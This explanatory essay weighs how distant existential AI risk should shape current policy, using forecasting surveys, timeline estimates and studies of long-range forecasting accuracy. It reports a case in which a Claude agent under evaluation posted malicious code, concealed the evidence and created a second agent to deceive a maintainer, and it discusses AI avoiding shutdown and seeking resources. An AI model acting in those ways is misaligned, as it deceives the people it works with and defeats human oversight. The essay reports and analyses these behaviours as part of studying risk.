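# How far a long-run existential risk from AI should shape present policy

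## What makes an AI risk distant or hard to see

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. It is the extreme end of global catastrophic risk, which covers any event that seriously harms or sets back civilisation worldwide, even if people later recover. Much of the public argument about AI danger concerns the next few years, but some of the danger may be thirty or more years away, and some may build up over a decade or two without a clear sign. When should such a risk change what governments do now? The costs of acting fall on people alive today, and any benefit may not show for decades.

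Any answer relies on probabilities. For house fires or plane crashes, an insurer can start from the base rate, which is how often such events have happened before. No AI system has ever ended or crippled a civilisation, so forecasters have little past data to start from. A probability in this field is therefore a degree of belief rather than a measurement. A forecaster who gives 10% would regard a bet at nine to one as fair, and another equally careful forecaster could give a different number on the same evidence.

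### How a small yearly risk adds up

The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. Cumulative risk is the probability that it happens at least once within a period. To get from the hazard rate to the cumulative risk, start with survival. If the hazard is h, the chance of getting through one year is 1 - h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 - h) multiplied together T times. Whatever remains is the cumulative risk:

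cumulative risk = 1 - (1 - h)^T

If the risk of disaster is 0.1% a year, the chance of no disaster in 20 years is 0.999^20, or about 98%. The cumulative risk reaches about 3% over 30 years and about 63% over 1,000 years. Adding up a thousand yearly risks of 0.1% would give 100%, which is too high because each year's risk applies only if disaster has not already happened.

If the hazard changes over time, the yearly survival chances differ, and the formula becomes 1 - (1 - h₁)(1 - h₂)...(1 - h_T). The comparison below counts from the start of 2027 and sets the constant hazard against one that is zero until 2050 and 1% a year from then on.

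| Years ahead | Constant hazard of 0.1% a year | No hazard until 2050, then 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 53.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

For the first twenty years, an observer could hardly tell these two worlds apart. The chance of no catastrophe by the end of 2046 is 98% under the constant hazard and 100% under the delayed one. Over a century, however, the delayed hazard is more than five times as likely to cause a catastrophe. An analyst with a twenty-year horizon (the span of years a forecast or policy looks ahead) would therefore wrongly rank the constant hazard as the more dangerous.

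The formula also treats h as known, which it never is for AI. Suppose an analyst thinks the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 0.2% a year. This analyst, too, will quote 0.1% for the coming year. The total risk over 30 years barely changes, at 2.9%, but over 1,000 years it is 43% instead of 63%, because the analyst gives a 50% chance that there is no hazard at all. So very long-run totals built from a single yearly guess deserve suspicion, while totals over a few decades are fairly robust to uncertainty about h.

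### Late, slow or hidden

An AI risk can go unseen over the next decade or two because the dangerous systems arrive later, because they arrive soon but cause harm slowly, or because the danger is present but leaves no clear evidence.

In the simplest case, an AI risk is distant because the systems capable of the harm do not exist for decades, so the hazard stays near zero and then climbs. Many experts think something like this is likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, panel members estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey set a high bar for AGI, defining it as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks,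 at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these medians imply about a 60% chance that no such system exists by 2050, though combining them this way is only roughly right. If the danger depends on systems of that strength, much of it lies well beyond the term of any government now in office.

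In a slow build-up, capable AI systems arrive early and the damage accumulates. Firms, courts and ministries might hand decisions to AI one at a time, with each handover sensible on its own, until people can no longer take the decisions back. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the date when a capability exists from the date when AI visibly takes charge. He places a point of no return between them, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. He expects the ability to change course to disappear gradually rather than at a single moment. The point of no return is the most important date for policy, but people may not notice when it passes.

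Inexperience could also slow AI's impact. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told Wiblin (2026) that even a superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) might start out like a brilliant new graduate, with no experience of any actual job. He guesses that it would take six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the work. That lag would delay economic upheaval, but it would less clearly delay a takeover, which may not require the same experience.

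An AI risk can also be hard to see because it is concealed. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a case that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in a lecture in Toronto in November. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid the evidence of what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. Because investigators discovered this attempt, it is evidence that agents try to conceal their actions, but not that they succeed. Successful concealment would leave no such record. Company secrecy can also hide a risk, even if no AI deceives anyone. Ord told Wiblin that he cannot rule out that transformative AI already exists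 in secret, though he thinks it unlikely.

A merely improbable risk is different from all of these. The chance of a large asteroid strike is tiny and about the same every year, so a strike will probably not happen in the next twenty years, but it could happen next year. The constant hazard in the table has this form. The delayed hazard is improbable before 2050 but more likely than not over the century as a whole. With a hidden danger, the true hazard may already be high while the observer's estimate is low. A minister who hears from an adviser that a catastrophe is "very unlikely in the next twenty years" therefore learns little about the risk in year thirty, or about whether the adviser would have seen the danger if it were there.

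Real cases can mix these features. Systems might arrive in the 2040s, do their harm over the following decade and conceal it throughout.

### Why the question is live in December 2026

A long horizon may seem an odd concern now, given that Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He helped invent the technique by which companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his Toronto lectures with this claim, calling it the most important sentence. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even an American president, would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would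 die. A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if some people survived.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that slow them down. He gave about one chance in three that superintelligence exists within a year if nobody slows development. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a risk of close to 50% over three years if the companies take no proactive steps. Under the cumulative-risk formula, a steady 10% a year comes to 27% in three years, so the figure near 50% reflects a risk that rises over time, a harsher condition, or both.

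Even with these numbers, there is a substantial chance that the world reaches 2030 without a takeover but with the problem unsolved. The size of that chance depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of scientific progress, or by being able to take over if it is misaligned (pursues goals its makers did not intend). The best estimates spread probability over many years.

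Ord published his own spread in March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, which means a 10% chance that transformative AI comes within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. The same essay gives the spread of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading voice for early arrival. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% range from 2027 to some point after 2050. His most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then and a 24% chance of arrival after January 2037. Part of the eight-year gap between the two medians comes from the different milestones, since AI could match top experts without immediately doubling the pace of science. Both spreads have an early peak and a long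 tail to the right, and Ord objects that people who quote one year from such a curve discard most of the information in it.

Ord's forecast had not changed by July, when he again gave Wiblin a median of 2038, but Kokotajlo's has since changed a good deal. He works at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that revises its forecasts every few months. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for a lesser milestone, AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August the project reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then in November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, write in *Q3.5 Timelines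 Update* (2026) that they had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. They now all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo had given a 28% chance of such AI arriving by January 2029.

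Some of that jump may come from a change in the question, because since August the group has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back. But METR's estimate was new information, and others changed their forecasts too. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence and urges people to favour work that produces results within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change and puts the chance of the automated research staff in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

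The expert panel's 2050 now looks late as a best guess. The panel answered half a year before METR's estimate, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on mostly short-range questions) had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Still, underestimating 18 months of progress does not show that a 25-year forecast is wrong. The panel's definition also requires affordable, broadly competent commercial systems, which may arrive after the first dangerous ones.

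Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed quickly, which is itself a reason to be careful about basing policy on them. Forethought reports that the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Governments that had planned around the first number would have been badly unprepared for the second, and those that plan around the second may find that AGI arrives later than they assumed. Mowshowitz, who takes early arrival seriously, argues that it is a bad plan to assume there will be more time than 2027, and also a bad plan to assume everything will happen in 2027 and have no fallback.

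### What governments could change now

Policies that address a long-run risk from AI vary widely in how much they restrict companies. The least restrictive is funding research on how to control AI systems or detect the dangers they pose, which a government can do without placing new limits on companies.

A stronger measure is to build the means of slowing down without yet using them. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which requests US government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories argue that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

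Legal duties on developers go further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the principles for legislation that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed at the end of November. They start with compulsory risk assessment, testing and audits, then add outside evaluators who work inside the companies with an employee's access, and a speed limit meant to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. The speed limit restrains development itself, whereas the earlier measures mostly produce information.

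The most restrictive proposals would stop work on advanced AI for years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that making the risk very small takes many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China allows. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a pause ends by default, whereas a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling case for lifting it.

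Measures taken now also change the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's early dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but in July the same group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. If governments managed that, a danger that Christiano places within three years would come much later, and they would have to maintain the restraint for more than a decade without the catastrophe it was meant to prevent having happened.

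## Where near-term and long-term estimates diverge

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of people how likely an AI disaster was by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Their answers show how disagreement about AI changes over longer periods. The next year the institute brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed.

### The 2022 tournament

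The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the others experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other large dangers. They refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, and the organisers offered prizes for well-argued written explanations. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and whoever came closest scored highest.

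Hadshar and the institute define an AI catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The medians come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
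| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about seven times for 2050 and under six times for 2100. Although the ratio shrinks, the gap grows from a third of a percentage point for 2030 to almost ten points for 2100. Expected harm depends on absolute probability, so the disagreement matters more to a government at long range.

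Superforecasters and experts also both put most of the century's catastrophe risk after 2050. Subtracting each group's 2050 median from its 2100 median gives only a rough estimate, but it puts the share at about two-thirds for the superforecasters and nearly three-fifths for the experts. A policy horizon that ends in 2050 would therefore miss most of the risk that either group forecasts.

The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 1.82% for catastrophe by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had 3%. This favours the lower numbers if people who predict other forecasters well also predict the world well. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters owed their higher scores to predicting one another, and that they are a small social group who often discuss forecasts.

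Superforecasters treated AI as a high priority despite their low estimates of its risk. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters ranked nuclear risk above AI only in the closing survey, which asked them to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that had spent nothing on any of these dangers.

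### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study in full, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published it in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

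The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. The sceptics also read the case for AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

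The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. A permanent AI takeover that left many people alive would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that do not lead to extinction.

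Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this slight convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously that spring, after the release of GPT-4. In a closing survey, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side put them, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

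### Comparing the same outcomes

The two groups look much closer in a survey that they took on longer-run outcomes. For the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would bring about at least one of a set of bad outcomes, and the concerned participants gave 40%. The set is much wider than existential catastrophe:

- People deliberately use AI to cause human extinction.
- AI intentionally causes human extinction.
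- AI causes human extinction by accident or as a side effect.
- AI, or people using it, cuts the population to less than half its 2023 level without causing extinction.
- Median human well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do great harm, for example by building a surveillance state.
- Median human well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because of misaligned AI, accidents or other effects that nobody intended.

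Well-being here is the score of the median country in the World Happiness Report, which was about 5.7 at the time. The survey did not require low well-being to be permanent, so some of these outcomes would not be existential catastrophes even on a broad definition.

The sceptics' headline estimate for the next 1,000 years implies a higher annual risk than their headline estimate for this century only because it covers a wider set of outcomes. A risk of 0.12% over the 77 years to 2100 corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 0.0016% a year. A risk of 30% over 1,000 years corresponds to about 0.036% a year, some 23 times as much. For the wider set of outcomes, however, the sceptics' median by 2100 was 7.6%, or about 0.10% a year. On the same outcomes, then, their average hazard over the millennium is only about a third of their hazard for this century.

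| Period | Sceptics: chance of a bad outcome | Sceptics: hazard per year | Concerned: chance of a bad outcome | Concerned: hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 0.10% | 35% | 0.56% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 0.14% | 3% | 0.05% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 0.035% | 1% | 0.002% |

The hazard rates are approximate, because medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole. The sceptics' medians for the three periods total almost 40%, but their median for the whole millennium was 30%. Even so, the concerned participants' figures imply that the world will be fairly safe if it gets through this century. The sceptics' hazard rate peaks in the next century, when it is about three times the concerned participants' rate.

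The sceptics were chosen for their doubts about AI extinction, yet they still saw a 7.6% chance of a severe AI-related harm by 2100, which matters a good deal for present policy. Most of that comes from the two well-being outcomes, with medians of 4% and 2.5%, while their medians for the three kinds of extinction sum to about 0.06%. Among the concerned participants, the largest single item was AI intentionally causing extinction, at 12%. The two groups therefore worry about different harms, and a policy such as limiting AI surveillance would address much of what the sceptics fear but little of what the concerned participants fear.

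### What the two sides disagree about

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four disagreements about AI that underlie the forecasts. One is how long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant domain. Both groups thought it very likely (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned) that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics expected the remaining tasks, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption to hold AI back long after that. The concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, and thought it could act in the physical world through computer systems or through people it had bribed or blackmailed.

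The groups differed most clearly on when they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". Some participants added that such a change need not be bad.

The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction. Many concerned participants relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with almost any final goal benefits from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. People might then die because they stood in the way, or because the AI used up what they needed to live. Sceptics accepted that this could happen but did not think anyone had shown it was likely. They argued that only a small share of possible goals would involve wiping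 people out, that violence and deception have drawbacks even for an AI, and that systems trained on human data might pick up human values.

The groups also disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain hard for an advanced AI. Sceptics stressed that many people live in remote places. But this explains only part of the gap, because the groups also gave very different probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The sceptics' estimate was 1% and the other group's was 32%.

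The two groups also disagreed about how well society would respond. Sceptics expected dangers to become apparent early enough for people to react, while concerned participants thought competition would push developers and governments to continue anyway.

A difference over what counts as good evidence underlies all four. Sceptics tended to think that humanity would die out only if a long series of things went wrong, and that such a series is unlikely. Concerned participants tended to think that a long series of things must go right for humanity to survive, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this is because anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to supply a theory, while anyone who expects precedent to hold can point to the record. Another reader replied that long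 arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counts heavily against it. The reply has force, but the superforecasters earned those records mostly on questions that resolved within two years.

### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

Much of the project went into looking for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four more for forecasts of about an hour. For every question, a participant gave the probability p that the event would happen and the risk of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then worked out the risk if it did not, using the rule that the two cases must average out to the participant's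 current estimate:

current risk = p × (risk if it happens) + (1 - p) × (risk if it does not)

In the study's example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate of the risk to 28% if that happened. The rule implies that she would lower it to 15.7% if it didn't happen.

The researchers scored each crux in two ways. Its value of information is how much a person expects to learn about the final question from the crux's answer, measured on a logarithmic scale. A crux scores well on this measure if its answer has a fair chance of changing the person's estimate a lot. Its value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's estimates.

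The crux expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. The study illustrates this crux with the median pair on the question, a sceptic and a concerned participant given the aliases Blake and Yael.

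| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current risk by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if evaluators make the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A positive finding would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because it would raise Yael's estimate and barely change Blake's. Without that finding, the gap would narrow because Yael's estimate would fall. The researchers combined the two forecasts of the finding into a single probability of 22.2%. The gaps in the two cases average 21.7 points when weighted by that probability, about one point less than the current gap. The published figure of 1.2 points out of 22.7 comes from the study's logarithmic measure, which shows a 5.35% reduction in disagreement.

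The expected narrowing is so small partly for a mathematical reason. Yael cannot expect to become less worried on average, since 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 is about 22.9, her current estimate. The same holds for Blake. If they agreed on the chance of the finding, their expected gap would stay at 22.7 points however strongly either reacted to it. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding less likely than Yael does, so the combined probability gives more weight than hers to the case in which her worry eases. Two people can therefore expect a crux to bring them much closer only if they make very different predictions about it and it matters a great deal to at least one of them. Few events before 2030 met both conditions, and the forecast runs for another 70 years after that.

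The sceptics' low initial estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%.

Other questions scored worse. The median member of either group thought that US economic growth averaging 4% a year to 2030 would have no bearing on the risk. For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about a list of five alignment researchers. The question about alignment researchers was expected to widen the gap between the groups by about 10%, because the median sceptic would ignore the answer.

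### Is the dispute mainly about timing?

The thousand-year figures and the 405-year gap between 2045 and 2450 suggest that the two sides foresee much the same danger and differ mainly over when it will come. One sceptic, James, said as much, and would have judged the risk very differently for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If this is right, a government could treat the sceptics' position as an argument about when to start acting.

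After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. Hadshar reports that the median risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Under the same assumption, the median risk by 2200 was 3% among the superforecasters and 7% among the experts. So the date of AGI explains little of the gap, and the time that AGI would need to cause extinction explains more. The comparison with the tournament is rough, because its question was stricter and the follow-up question used only the phrase "human extinction", without further detail.

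The adversarial collaboration supports the same conclusion. The concerned participants gave a 43% chance that world output would jump by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Even if that happened, the median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.5%, against 26% for the median concerned participant. Ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk because it would show how powerful AI had become, while eight thought it would lower the risk, some of them because it would show that people could control such AI.

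Timing therefore explains a good part of the disagreement about severe harm in general, but much less of the disagreement about extinction this century. The two groups nearly agree over 1,000 years, but the sceptics may have been thinking of lasting misery and the concerned participants of extinction. The survey did not ask which of the six outcomes people expected after 2100.

People may disagree less about policy than about either the near-term or the long-term estimates. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same response as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high".

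### How much weight the figures can bear

With eleven people on each side, a few different recruits could have changed the medians. At the start, the sceptics' forecasts ranged from one in a billion to 3%, and the concerned participants' from 4% to 65%. Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants to see how much chance had affected the rankings, and found that the order of most of the sceptics' cruxes was largely noise.

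The organisers also chose people because they disagreed, so neither median represents experts or forecasters in general. They began their search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, whose researchers would also judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. A different funder with different contacts might have found people who were worried for other reasons, though these links do not show bias.

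Many of the questions were vague, and some answers were unstable. A participant called Wesley called one forecast essentially meaningless because everything depended on who judged the evidence. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on whether AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030, their median estimate of the risk if it did was 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate. Nobody has shown that people can forecast technology well over such long periods. The numbers are most useful as a record of what each side believed and which evidence each side said would matter.

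### The 2030 cruxes that events have already touched

The case of the Claude agent that posted malicious code and tried to deceive a maintainer bears on two cruxes. The first asked whether an AI system that had cost at least $10 million would seek power, for example by hacking or manipulating people, and whether its developer would then try to disable or destroy it. The agent's behaviour resembles those examples, but the crux is met only if the developer also responds in that way. The second, the METR crux, requires evaluators to find replication, resource acquisition and evasion of shutdown together, and posting malicious code and trying to deceive a maintainer do not meet that requirement.

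In 2023, participants had already said how they would interpret such a finding. Kim, a sceptic, would have raised their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, reasoning that self-copying AI by 2030 would mean real danger over the following 70 years. James thought that models might barely pass the test, and that their success would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Ume, a concerned participant, would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3%, because they thought a system that openly displayed such abilities would most likely be aligned.

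The crux that most divided the groups was whether, by 2030, at least three of a group of five alignment researchers that includes Paul Christiano will say that their estimated probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 has halved. Christiano's warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years is some evidence against such a drop, although a takeover is not necessarily an existential catastrophe by the study's definition.

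The institute's review of the earlier tournament's short-term questions, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. It also reports no clear link between accuracy on those questions and views of long-term risk. This bears on a question that Rosenberg and colleagues left open in 2024, which is how much more to trust one side's forecast for 2100 if that side turns out to be right about AI in 2030.

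## The record of forecasts and warnings made decades ahead

Long before AI became a public worry, people were making forecasts and issuing warnings about events ten to fifty years ahead, and many of those dates have passed. The accuracy of those predictions is the nearest thing to a test of whether a thirty-year estimate of AI risk should be trusted.

### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

An obvious way to test long-range forecasting is to collect old forecasts and count how many came true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried this for Open Philanthropy, which makes long-range forecasts when it decides on grants. He searched for earlier studies of this kind and commissioned a new one, but learned little of value from any of them.

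Many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong, but some are precise enough. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong, but not badly. The rise after 1972 was about four-fifths of the one predicted. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is much harder to judge. Muehlhauser asks how many services count as many, and whether a machine that beats people at chess has a high IQ. If it does, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but if the author meant broad intelligence, it failed.

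Even an exact claim is hard to grade without knowing how confident the forecaster was. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Most long-range forecasters in the exercises Muehlhauser found gave no probability, or used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which readers interpret very differently.

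A good score also means little without a baseline, since it takes no skill to predict that world population will be above five billion in ten years. A fair assessment compares forecasters with a simple alternative, such as extending the existing trend or polling educated people at the time, but old exercises rarely left enough material for the comparison. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check the results. Forecasters who expect no check have less reason to be careful, and may predict whatever gets attention.

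Because of these gaps, supporters and skeptics of long-range forecasting have mostly argued from anecdotes about a few famous successes or failures.

### A test over 25 years

One set of forecasts avoids most of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists for probability forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues then scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

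Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups forecast whether each of 21 candidates would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the declaration with a test. The candidates included Pakistan, Iran, Sweden and "any terrorist group" as a single entry. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes, such as one between Russia and Ukraine. Participants counted as experts on a topic if they had worked or written on it professionally.

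Tetlock and colleagues graded the answers mainly with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (f - x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 - 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything. The averages below cover all three horizons.

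| Topic | Share that changed within 25 years | Experts' score | Non-experts' score | Growth in error per year of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Border changes and secessions | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

On proliferation, the experts clearly did better. At 25 years their score was about 0.05, where lower is better. Someone who knew in advance that 12% of the candidates would acquire nuclear weapons, and answered 12% every time, would have scored about 0.105, so the experts knew something about which countries would do it. When they gave a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the non-experts, so they did not earn their score by predicting proliferation everywhere.

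In forecasts about borders, expertise made no measurable difference, and error grew two and a half times as fast with the horizon. Both groups scored about 0.15 at 25 years, slightly better than the 0.174 that someone could score by knowing only the overall frequency.

Nuclear proliferation is probably easier to forecast because a bomb requires a long engineering programme, which outsiders can watch, and a government with a strong motive. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues think that most of the experts' judgements might be reproduced by asking whether a state has an active programme, whether its government believes the state's existence is threatened, and whether allies,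 sanctions or aid could dissuade it. Nobody has an equally good checklist for forecasting the collapse of a state or the outcome of a border war.

The study has serious flaws, which it lists. Only four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were proliferation experts. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of ten percentage points, and the organisers told them to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero. Such a scale would record a 3% chance of catastrophe as zero, and much of the dispute about AI concerns probabilities of about that size.

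The organisers also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and the period was fairly calm, so a sceptic could argue that the test was too easy. The experts still beat the non-experts when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the three countries that went nuclear, so the result does not depend on easy cases like Sweden. But it shows only that skill at 25 years is possible on a favourable topic, and gives little evidence of how common such skill is. Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extrapolated them. Shortly after year 50, forecasts about borders would become no better than answering 50% to every question, while the proliferation experts would still beat that standard at year 100. These projections extend 25 years of data to a century, so they warrant the same caution as other long-range forecasts.

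### The forecast that nobody can grade

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This question is closer to existential risk from AI than the ordinary ones are, because no one had used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945 and one large event would matter more than all the ordinary outcomes combined.

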